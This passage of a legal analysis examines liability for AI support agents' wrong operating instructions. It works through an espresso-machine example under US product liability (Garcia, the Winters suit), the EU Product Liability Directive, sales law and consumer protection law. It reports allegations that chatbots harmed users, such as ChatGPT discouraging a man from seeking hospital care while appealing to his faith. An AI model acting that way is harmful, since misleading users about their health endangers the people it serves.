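*Garcia* is the best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking with fictional characters on the app Character A.I. and died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims.

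In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death. She treated the app as a product only "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. This excluded claims based only on what a character wrote. The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms.

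Conway also let the failure-to-warn claim continue because Garcia had alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025), the claim against Google survived partly because Google had allegedly contributed technology and infrastructure to the app, which could make Google a component manufacturer. An AI supplier behind a support agent could face a similar claim.

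Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the app's output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory. A later court that classed such output as protected speech might be more cautious about imposing liability for it, including for wrong operating instructions.

No higher court reviewed the ruling. The court denied a request to certify an early appeal in July 2025, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. Lawyers still describe the outcome differently. McWaters and Stubblefield write that the court agreed the app was a product,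 while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as unresolved. Conway called the app a product for the design claims, but only in a preliminary ruling that was never tested at trial.

Courts also disagree about other software. A federal court in California examined social media platforms feature by feature and found some features similar enough to physical goods to count as products. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California state court found that whole platforms are not products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the product claims in that case never reached the jury, but that the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. A plaintiff whose product claims fail can therefore still win on negligence.

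SCOCAblog argues that a platform is a product because its design is the same for everyone, even if the content varies. That argument helps people who complain about endless scrolling, but it is less helpful to someone injured by a particular answer, because the answer is part of the content.

### What design claim could the customer make?

A wrong instruction is content, so if other courts follow *Garcia*, the espresso customer cannot simply argue that the agent was defective because its answer was wrong. The customer would have to identify a fault in how the agent was built.

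Under the Restatement (Third), a claimant alleging a design defect must also show a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey writes that few courts have adopted this demanding rule in full, but most weigh a design's risks against its benefits, so a cheap and practical alternative is useful evidence almost everywhere. The espresso customer could suggest several:

- The software could keep each safety warning attached to its procedure when it divides the manual into chunks.
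- It could display the manufacturer's own warning, word for word, above any answer about opening the boiler.
- A second program could compare the draft answer with the manual and block it if a safety step was missing.
- The agent could refuse certain questions and pass them to a trained employee.

The first two would probably cost little for a company with a few dozen machines. The last could be expensive for a large retailer and would make the agent less useful, so a court might not consider it reasonable for every product.

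The deployer would object that all of these are really complaints about content, since any wrong answer could have been avoided by a different design. The objection has some force, because a lost warning does harm only through the words the customer reads, whereas an age check is missing regardless of what the characters write.

One way to separate the two kinds of claim is to ask whether an expert could find the fault by inspecting the system, without first knowing about the bad answer. For example, an expert could see that the software routinely separates procedures from their warnings. A claim that the model should have mentioned the pressure concerns only one answer. *Garcia* can be read to support this test, but Conway did not state it.

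Her explanation of causation could support a broader claim. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", and a customer could say the same of almost any wrong answer. She probably did not mean to go that far, because her exclusion of ideas and expressions would then have very little effect.

The strength of the claim therefore depends on how the error happened. If the software separated the warning from the procedure, the customer can point to a definite fault. If the model received the warning and randomly left it out, the customer must argue that the deployer should have added a check. As in a negligence claim, proving either could cost more than the 6,000 at stake.

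### The medical advice suit and other pending cases

A suit over medical advice may test these arguments more directly than *Garcia* did. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to the wrong cause for weeks and discouraged him from going to hospital, and that he then nearly died of blood clots in his lungs. OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.

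The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the lawsuit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. It is fairly similar to the espresso case, since a person asked what to do, received a wrong answer and was physically injured. But ChatGPT is not a support agent for a product that OpenAI sold him, and Winters describes months of conversation in which the chatbot appealed to his faith, whereas the espresso customer asked one question.

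It is uncertain how much Winters's case against OpenAI will clarify product liability. In *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing Winters, lists eight causes of action, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. The group also alleges that OpenAI failed to build adequate guardrails, which resembles a design claim. A court could decide the negligence claim without ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. No decision was known in early December 2026.

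Other claimants have explicitly framed bad chatbot advice as a product problem. Futurism describes a family's separate suit that blames ChatGPT's bad advice on defective design choices. Rinkerman reports that the complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in May 2026 over a university shooting, lists "hazardous or unsafe guidance, instructions, or recommendations" among ChatGPT's dangers as a product. It would greatly help the espresso customer if a court accepted this wording, but so far the wording is only an allegation.

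In February 2026, the California judge in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026) ordered the coordination of a group of suits against OpenAI. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) gives the number of suits as twelve. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge without deciding whether any of them has merit, so McWaters and Stubblefield read too much into the title of the proceedings when they take it as a further sign that courts are willing to accept product claims against AI.

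No American appellate court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot or its answer is a product. Trial courts have mostly decided preliminary points. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over two deaths after considering whether it overlapped too much with cases in state court (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

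Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill two senators introduced in September 2025 that would class AI systems as products. According to Rinkerman's summary, the bill would mainly make developers liable, and deployers only in certain circumstances, such as when they substantially modify a system. The espresso retailer and its AI supplier might then argue over whether loading a few hundred manuals into a finished agent counts as a substantial modification.

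### Which product is defective, and how much the customer recovers

The choice between the two arguments also affects how much the claimant can recover. Under the Restatement (Third), product liability covers injury and damage to the claimant's other property, but not damage to the defective product itself. If the agent's answer damages a machine, the owner therefore cannot use product liability to recover the machine's value when the machine is the defective product, but may be able to when the agent is, because the machine then counts as other property.

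| Loss | Amount | Machine is the defective product | Agent is the defective product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burns | 4,000 | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Damaged worktop | 500 | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Damaged espresso machine | 900 | Not recoverable | Recoverable |
| Renting a replacement | 600 | Not recoverable | Recoverable |
| Total recoverable | | 4,500 | 6,000 |

The table assumes that the customer proves the defect and that it caused the accident. The rent again follows the machine.

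The argument that would bring in more money is currently harder to win in the United States. In version A, the customer would do better to start with the manufacturer's failure to warn when it answered the question, and add the design claim if the logs show that the software separated the warning from the procedure. In version B, the argument that the machine was defective is weak against both companies, so a product claim against the retailer would depend mostly on whether the court treats the retailer's AI agent as a product.

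A Canadian customer could sue whichever company ran the agent for carelessly failing to mention the danger, without basing the claim on a defective product. The customer would have to show what a careful company would have done differently.

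## What do the EU's new product liability rules change?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability for defective products and replaces a directive from 1985. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but Article 4(1) of the directive includes it.

The directive is much less clear about whether a program can be defective because of the words it produces, which is the question that matters to a customer who followed a wrong operating instruction. No court is known to have decided it, so the conclusions about the espresso machine are inferences from the directive's text and from an older case about horseradish.

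### Which products, and in which countries?

Under Article 2(1), the new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) moved it a day earlier. The 1985 directive covers only products placed on the market before 9 December 2026, so without the correction neither directive would have covered a product placed on the market on that day.

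The old rules still cover an espresso machine sold in 2025, and a support agent launched in spring 2026 unless the company later substantially modifies it. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, Article 4(18) of the directive counts a change as substantial only if it affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also alters a hazard, creates one or raises the risk. Replacing the agent's language model might qualify, but loading next month's manuals probably wouldn't. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes the rule more broadly, suggesting that "any substantial modification or update" could bring an older product under the new rules.

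The directive binds companies only through national laws, which each of the 27 member states has to pass by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had passed theirs (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in the second week of October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). At least four parliaments have therefore passed laws, and there may be more because no complete count for December is known.

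Many countries will be late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament. Bulgaria had not done so by 27 November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), although its draft would apply retroactively to products from 9 December. In a country with no new law, an injured customer would probably have to use the old national rules for now. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no significant progress there in June.

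### Who is liable, and for which losses?

The manufacturer is the first party liable (Article 8). For software, that includes the developer, and Article 4(10) adds a company that presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on the product. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the name or trademark is enough by itself to make a company a "producer" (De Brauw, *Trademark holders are "producers" for product liability purposes, according to CJEU*, 2022). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise treats a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand as liable without fault.

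The retailer in version B could therefore have two roles. It only distributes the espresso machine, but it probably counts as the manufacturer of a third-party agent that it offers under its own name. This holds even though the chat is free, because Article 4(7) covers products supplied free of charge.

As a distributor of the machine, the retailer is liable only if the customer cannot identify a liable company in the EU and the retailer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month (Article 8(3)). The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer, and that could include an AI supplier. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too.

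Article 6 covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It also covers the material losses that follow, such as wages lost because of a burn. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes recitals, numbered explanations that help courts interpret its articles. Under recital 24, pure economic loss does not trigger liability on its own, so a passenger who overpaid for a flight, like Jake Moffatt, would get nothing under the directive.

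The new directive makes small claims for property damage more worthwhile by removing a deduction. Under the old rules in Austria and Croatia, claimants had to bear the first €500 of such damage themselves. If the espresso example were in euros, the customer would have recovered nothing for the €500 worktop under those rules.

### What the customer has to prove

The customer must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them (Article 10(1)), but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires (Article 7(1)). Under Recital 30, the expectations that count are those of the public at large.

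This moves the argument away from how much testing was reasonable. If the agent leaves out the pressure step in one in 100 answers, a company that tested it 300 times could be just as liable as one that never tested it. The company can still argue that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect AI, but the customer would reply that people are entitled to expect the pressure step in any instructions for opening a boiler. Recital 32 gives the customer some support, because under it a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

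Once the customer has shown that the claim is plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it has (Article 9). A screenshot of the answer and a copy of the manual would probably be enough to show this. The customer could then ask for test records, earlier complaints, and logs showing which passages the software retrieved. A court can require the company to present this material in an understandable form, and under recital 42 the company may have to compile new documents. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The company only has to disclose evidence it still has, which may not include old chat logs.

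Several presumptions in Article 10 also help the customer, though the company can rebut each of them:

- The court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence it has to disclose, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction. The example in recital 46 is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A fluent answer with one step missing is much less obvious.
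- If the customer has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm when the harm is typical of that defect. Scalds are typical of a missing pressure step.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the customer needs to show only that a defect, or a causal link, is likely.

The last presumption could matter most, because it could reduce the customer's need for costly expert evidence. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and the customer does not have to explain how the AI works to show the difficulty. Faegre Drinker reports that Finland and Sweden both dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which may make their rules even more generous to customers.

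A company can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the cause is software within its control (Article 11). It can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant to this test (Recital 52).

The defence that a defect was undiscoverable would be hard to use for an omission in one of every 100 answers. Even an omission in one of every 10,000 can be discovered with enough time and computing power, and this defence, unlike one in negligence, does not depend on how much testing was reasonable. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the draft laws keep the defence, while Finland's leaves it out.

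These advantages matter only if a wrong instruction can make something a defective product in the first place.

### The horseradish column

On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The columnist, a member of a religious order and an expert in herbal medicine, told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused her severe pain. She sued the publisher, Krone.

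The Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *An article in a printed newspaper that provides inaccurate health advice* (2021) explains that it was not. The judges treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium. Only a product's "inherent characteristics" determine whether it is defective, and the advice was not one of them because it did not concern the newspaper's presentation or use. The publisher, printer and author were not strictly liable, but the reader could still sue on other grounds, such as carelessness.

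*Product Liability for Information products?*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, supports the outcome in *Krone* but questions some of the arguments. *Krone* is uncomfortably close to the espresso case because in both, someone was physically injured after following a practical instruction that contained one serious error.

The new directive takes much the same approach. Under recital 13, information is not a product, and product liability rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. This exclusion appears only in a recital, which can guide a court's reading of the articles but cannot override them.

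### The agent as a defective product

The customer's most direct argument is that the agent is software, software is a product, and this software was unsafe. Recital 13 mentions AI systems and includes programs that people use through the cloud. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, started from the position that an AI app is a service.

The company would reply that the customer was hurt by following information. The publisher of an e-book on descaling would not be strictly liable for leaving out the pressure step, and the company could fairly ask why it should be strictly liable for the same sentence because software wrote it. The directive also does not apply to services as such (recital 17), so it would not cover the same answer from an employee by phone. In *Krone*, the Court referred to advice on the use of "another physical item", which could describe an espresso machine as well as the horseradish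 in that case.

The customer can reasonably reply that *VI v KRONE* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021) interpreted the 1985 directive, which defined products as movable things and electricity and did not mention software. A newspaper also only carries advice that someone else wrote, so the printing can be perfect when the advice is wrong, whereas a support agent produces the advice itself. If the agent omits a safety step, the cause lies in its model, search or data, which are plausibly inherent characteristics of the software.

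The examples in recital 13 support the same conclusion. Unlike the contents of an e-book, which are fixed before anyone opens it, a generated answer does not exist until the program runs. The recital also states that software can cause damage "through its execution". The company could object that this phrase fits a program that overheats a boiler better than one that generates text about the boiler.

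As in American design claims after *Garcia*, the customer's case seems stronger when the software has a definite fault than when the only evidence is one bad answer. If a court applied *Krone* to every generated answer, the directive would give chatbot users little protection, even though its drafters expressly included AI systems. That is a reason to read *Krone* narrowly, but judges could decide that the drafters were thinking mainly of AI that controls machines.

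### Website chat or built-in assistant?

The customer could instead argue that the agent is part of the espresso machine. Article 4(3) defines a "related service" as a digital service integrated into a product, or connected with it, so that the product could not perform one or more of its functions without the service. A related service within the manufacturer's control counts as a component, and a defective component can make the machine defective.

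A chat on a website fails this test because the machine would still brew coffee, and the owner could still descale it, if the manufacturer switched the chat off.

A machine with a built-in voice assistant is different. Suppose the owner tells it to start descaling, and the assistant reads out the steps and runs the cycle. The machine could not respond to spoken commands without the assistant, and Recital 17 lists a voice assistant that controls products as an example of a related service. The list also includes traffic data for a navigation system. Since traffic data is information, the drafters cannot have meant to exclude every form of harmful information.

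An assistant that only answers questions is less certain to qualify, because the directive does not define "functions". If the manufacturer advertises that the machine can explain its own maintenance, the customer could reasonably call that one of its functions. The manufacturer would reply that functions are things like brewing and steaming.

The assistant must also be within the manufacturer's control. Under recital 18, another company's service can meet this condition if the manufacturer presents it as part of the product. Merely recommending a brand is not enough. The retailer's website agent in version B would meet neither condition, because the machine works without it and the manufacturer never made it part of the machine.

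*Krone* is a much weaker objection when the assistant is built into the machine, because the descaling advice concerns that machine, whereas the horseradish advice had nothing to do with how to use a newspaper. The manufacturer also could not argue that the error arose after the sale, because Article 11(2) removes that defence for related services within the manufacturer's control.

### The answer as part of the machine's instructions

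The customer could also argue that the machine is the product and the agent's answer is part of its instructions. Under Article 7(2)(a), a court must consider a product's presentation, including the instructions for its "assembly, installation, use and maintenance". Descaling is maintenance, and the article does not require the instructions to be on paper or in the box.

*Krone* arguably helps the customer here. If advice matters when it concerns the use of the product itself, a manufacturer's answer about its own espresso machine should matter. The information exclusion is less of an obstacle too, because the customer is not claiming that the answer is a product. A wrong printed manual can make a machine defective in the same way. (EU sales law has separate rules on installation instructions.)

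Timing is the difficulty, as it is in American law. Under Article 7(2)(e), the court must consider the moment when the machine went on the market or, if later, when it left the manufacturer's control. An ordinary espresso machine leaves that control when the manufacturer sells it, so the manufacturer can argue that the defect arose afterwards.

The customer could reply that Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and that the manufacturer controls its own agent. This argument would probably fail, because Article 4(5) defines control in terms of a product's components, modifications and updates, and a separate website chat is none of these.

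The timing objection is again much weaker if, instead of a manual, the box contains a code that opens the agent. It is also weaker if the manufacturer can still update the machine's software, because recital 19 treats such a machine as remaining within the manufacturer's control.

None of this works well in version B, where the retailer gave the answer. Reed Smith explains that Denmark's draft would make distributors prove they were not careless, but only after the customer has proved that the product was defective. A Danish customer would therefore still have to show that the retailer's chat made the manufacturer's otherwise sound machine defective.

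### What the espresso machine's owner could recover

The table assumes that the customer wins on the argument in question, uses the machine at home and was not at fault. It also assumes that the new law covers the relevant product. For an owner who bought the machine in 2025, only the last column could apply, and only if the agent itself went on the market after 8 December 2026.

| Loss | Amount | Machine is the defective product | Separate website agent is the defective product |
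| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burns | 4,000 | Covered | Covered |
| Damaged worktop | 500 | Covered | Covered |
| Damaged espresso machine | 900 | Not covered | Arguably covered |
| Renting a replacement | 600 | Not covered | Arguably covered |
| Total | | 4,500 | 4,500 to 6,000 |

If the customer bases the claim on a built-in assistant or on the machine's instructions, the machine is the defective product, and Article 6 excludes the 900 and the 600 with it. The result is the same if the customer sues over a built-in assistant as software in its own right, because Article 6 also excludes damage to a product caused by a component that the product's manufacturer integrated.

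A separate website agent is not a component of the machine, so the machine is arguably just another piece of the customer's property. The customer could then claim all 6,000, but only by winning the argument that *Krone* makes hardest, which in version B is also the only realistic argument for strict liability under the directive. For most customers, it is safer to expect 4,500, and the remaining 1,500 would have to come from another kind of claim.

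A café owner would do worse. The directive would still cover the burns, but not a worktop or machine used only for the business.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on carelessness, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to the AI's harmful output.

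The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters most where the Product Liability Directive does not apply. Someone who loses only money, or who sues a deployer that does not count as the agent's manufacturer, must rely on national law on negligence and evidence. People injured by a website chat's answers will also have to rely on national law if the courts decide that *Krone* covers generated answers. Article 2(4) of the Product Liability Directive preserves national claims on grounds other than a product's defectiveness, but Faegre Drinker considers it unsettled whether German claimants can still use fault-based liability alongside the new rules.

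In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). But the Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and it does not give the espresso machine owner who was burned a claim for compensation.

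The withdrawn proposal would have helped this customer only a little. An agent that explains how to descale a coffee machine is unlikely to count as high-risk AI, so the disclosure rules would probably not have applied. The customer would still have had to prove that the company was careless.

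## What can a customer claim under sales and consumer protection law?

A customer who cannot prove carelessness may still have a claim under sales law, which holds sellers to their promises about the goods, or under laws that ban companies from misleading consumers. Legislators wrote most of these rules with the purchase in mind, but the owner of the espresso machine asked about descaling after buying it. No court is known to have applied any of these rules to a support agent's operating instructions, so what follows about the espresso machine is inference.

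### EU sales law and the IKEA clause

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Sale of Goods Directive, makes sellers responsible to consumers for goods that do not conform to the contract. Under Article 8, a fault caused by incorrect installation counts as a defect in the goods if the customer was supposed to install them and made the mistake because of "shortcomings in the installation instructions provided by the seller". The seller is responsible even if it prepared the instructions carefully.

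Suppose the espresso machine connects to the water mains, and the retailer's agent gives instructions that leave out a pressure reducer the manual requires. If the pump fails as a result, the customer can choose between a free repair and a replacement, unless one of them is impossible or disproportionately expensive. If the retailer does neither, the customer can ask for a lower price or, unless the defect is minor, return the machine for a refund.

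These remedies cover the 900 for the machine and little else. The directive leaves damages to national law (Article 3(6)), so a claim for a burn or a ruined worktop needs another legal basis. Recovering the 600 for a rented machine is also doubtful, because the directive allows but does not require the seller to lend the customer a machine during a repair.

Whether Article 8 covers an answer given after the sale is unclear. The article sets no date by which the seller must provide the instructions, but under Article 10 the seller is generally liable only for defects that exist at delivery. That would include a flawed leaflet in the box but not a flawed chat answer given later. But Article 8 also covers mistakes by the seller's own installers, who may arrive a week after delivery. Since the seller can be liable for those later mistakes, there is a reasonable chance that Article 8 also covers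 a wrong answer given on installation day.

Article 8 covers only installation, so it does not apply to descaling, which is maintenance. But Article 7 requires the seller to deliver goods with any "other instructions" the consumer may reasonably expect, which for an espresso machine probably include how to descale it. A correct manual in the box satisfies this requirement, but replacing the manual with a link to an unreliable agent might not.

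Article 7 also takes account of public statements by the seller or manufacturer, but a statement does not bind a seller who shows that it could not have influenced the decision to buy. That exception covers the descaling answer, and a private chat is hardly a public statement.

The customer has a harder case in Version A, where the manufacturer runs the agent, because these claims are against the seller. Goods that need digital content or a digital service to work are an exception. If the machine will not run without the manufacturer's app, Article 8 also covers installation instructions from the app's supplier, and the shop that sold the machine must fix the fault. A parallel EU rule, set out in Better Regulation's *Article 9 Incorrect integration of the digital content or digital service* (2019), treats digital content or a digital service as defective if the trader's instructions led the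 customer to connect it wrongly to their own devices or network.

National contract law may give the customer a stronger claim for the burns. In Germany, a sales contract also obliges the seller to take care of the buyer's health and property, and once the buyer proves a breach of that duty, the Civil Code presumes that the seller was at fault. The retailer in version B would then have to prove that it was not at fault. The customer would still have to show that the answer breached the duty, and that may again depend partly on what a careful retailer would have done.

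### Express warranties in the United States

Nearly every American state has adopted section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales. Under it, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller does not have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, and can still be liable after honestly believing the statement.

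In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a 13-year-old was using the Golfing Gizmo, a practice golf ball on a cord that his mother had given him. The packaging described it as completely safe and promised that the ball would not hit the player. His club caught the cord, and the ball struck him on the head and caused brain damage. The California Supreme Court held that the statement on the packaging was an express warranty and that the defendants had broken it.

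The promise about the Gizmo was on the box when his mother bought it. For statements made after the sale, the Code's official commentary gives the example of a buyer who asks for an extra assurance while collecting the goods. It treats the assurance as a change to the contract and does not require the buyer to pay more for it. Courts have disagreed about how far this rule extends. An answer to a maintenance question eight months after delivery is hard to describe as part of any bargain.

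An express warranty can cover use as well as installation, depending on how the answer is worded. "You can safely open the cap as soon as the machine is off" is a statement of fact about the machine. A list of descaling steps is less clearly a statement of fact, because it tells the customer what to do rather than describing the machine. The customer would have to argue that the list implied the machine was safe to descale that way.

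In version B, the warranty claim would be strong if the customer had asked about descaling before buying and the agent had given that assurance about the cap. The retailer would be liable however thoroughly it had tested the agent. Section 2-715 of the Code allows damages for injury and property damage caused by a breach of warranty, and for some further losses, so the customer could plausibly recover all 6,000. The customer would have to notify the retailer of the problem within a reasonable time.

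In the original example, the claim would probably fail because the customer already owned the machine and the agent only listed steps. It would probably fail in Version A too. Many states let buyers enforce a manufacturer's express warranty without a direct contract with the manufacturer, but that doesn't solve either of these problems.

### Section 50 of the UK Consumer Rights Act

Unusually, the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 can bind a trader to statements it makes after the sale. Under section 50, what a trader tells a consumer about itself or its service becomes a term of their contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to enter the contract or when making a later decision about the service.

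But section 50 applies to contracts for services, and the espresso machine counts as goods. The chat may be a service, but it is free, and English law does not usually recognise a contract unless each side gives something of value.

A customer with a paid maintenance plan would be better placed to claim over some of the agent's statements. If the agent wrote that the plan included a yearly visit from a technician, and the customer relied on that when renewing it, the retailer would have to honour the statement, reduce the price or possibly pay damages. That rule may not cover a missing pressure step, because the step concerns the machine rather than the retailer or its plan. If the plan included advice by chat, the customer would more naturally claim under section 49, which requires reasonable care and skill, but would again have to prove carelessness.

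For goods, section 15 of the Act covers faulty installation only when the trader did the work or was responsible for it. A British customer who installed the machine by following the agent's wrong steps has no direct equivalent of the IKEA clause to rely on.

### Misleading practices in the EU and Germany

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans companies from misleading consumers before, during or after a transaction. The Court of Justice considered a single wrong answer in *UPC Magyarország* (2015), where a Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one person, the company had not meant to mislead him, and he could have found the right date himself. All three points would help a customer who was misled by an AI agent's rare mistake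 about something printed in the manual.

However, the answer must be likely to influence a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product. Deciding when to open a boiler cap does not look like one. Deciding to do a job yourself instead of paying someone might be, because that is a decision not to buy a service. On this reading, the directive would fit the descaling answer less well than the Bunnings answer, which explained a job that only an electrician could lawfully do.

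Germany implements these rules in its Unfair Competition Act, which the consumer association used to obtain its injunction in Hamm. Individual consumers cannot seek an injunction under the Act. Since 2022 they have been able to claim damages, but only if the company intentionally or carelessly misled them into making a transactional decision. An association can obtain an injunction even if the company did not act intentionally or carelessly.

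### Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits conduct "in trade or commerce" that misleads or deceives, or is likely to. A business can breach it without being careless, even if the customer bought nothing, and a half-truth can be a breach. Anyone who loses money because of the conduct can claim damages under section 236.

The words "in trade or commerce" exclude some wrong instructions. In *Concrete Constructions v Nelson* (1990), a building worker who fell down a shaft alleged that his foreman had misinformed him about how a grate was fastened. Australia's High Court held that an instruction from one employee to another on a building site was not conduct in trade or commerce. A retailer's answer to a customer about a machine it sold them almost certainly is conduct in trade or commerce, and the section covers instructions about use as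 well as installation.

The espresso customer would have a good claim in version A or B, because a list that omits the pressure step misleads the reader about how to do the job safely. But section 137C of the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, the federal statute that contains the Consumer Law, bars damages for personal injury in claims based on section 18. The customer could recover 2,000 (500 for the worktop, 900 for the machine and 600 for the rental), but would need another claim, such as negligence, to recover the 4,000 for the burns. This is almost the reverse of the EU's product liability rules, which cover the burns but may not cover the machine or the rental.

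The national regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, treats the Consumer Law as technology-neutral, which implies that a company is as liable for a misleading chatbot as for a misleading brochure. In a case the regulator brought over software, a court in 2022 fined the hotel-comparison site Trivago 44.7 million Australian dollars for misleading users about cheap rooms. Trivago's algorithm had given prominence to offers from booking sites that paid it more per click. The regulator is not known to have sued over a support agent's answer. If it did, it could seek an injunction under section 18, but to obtain a fine it would have to rely on a more specific ban, such as the one on false statements about goods.

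### Federal and state law in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive practices, but customers cannot sue under it. The agency's 1983 policy statement describes a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and to affect their conduct or decisions about a product. This test covers conduct such as opening a boiler, so it could suit operating instructions better than the EU's test does. In practice, the FTC has focused on how companies advertise their AI. For example, it acted against DoNotPay for selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's.

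Every state also has its own law on deceptive practices, and most let customers sue. Some allow double or triple damages and legal fees, which could make a claim for 2,000 worth a lawyer's time. As in Australia, these laws may not cover burns. Washington State's law, for example, compensates only injury to someone's "business or property".

Under Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI made the offending statement. The state's consumer protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. California's AB 316 restricts a related defence, that the AI acted autonomously.

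The Utah provision stops a company from blaming the AI for a wrong answer, but someone must still show that the answer broke an existing law. Utah's main consumer sales statute has traditionally defined deceptive acts as things a supplier does "knowingly or intentionally". Nobody at the company knows what the agent is about to write, and the provision does not specify whose knowledge counts instead.

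The table compares the routes as they would apply to a customer with a wrong operating instruction.

| Law | Answer after the sale | Use as well as installation | Who can seek what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Sale of Goods Directive, Article 8 | Uncertain | No | Customer: repair, replacement, price reduction or refund |
| US express warranty | Difficult | Yes | Customer: damages, including for injury |
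| UK Consumer Rights Act, section 50 | Yes | Only statements about the trader or a service | Customer: repeat performance, price reduction, possibly damages |
| German Unfair Competition Act | Yes, if it affects a transactional decision | Doubtful | Associations and competitors: injunction; customer: damages for carelessness |
| Australian Consumer Law, section 18 | Yes | Yes | Customer: damages, but not for injury; regulator: injunction |
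| US federal ban on deceptive practices | Probably | Probably | FTC: mainly orders to stop |
| US state laws on deceptive practices | Varies | Varies | Customer in most states: damages; state: injunction or fine |

### New York City's proposed rules

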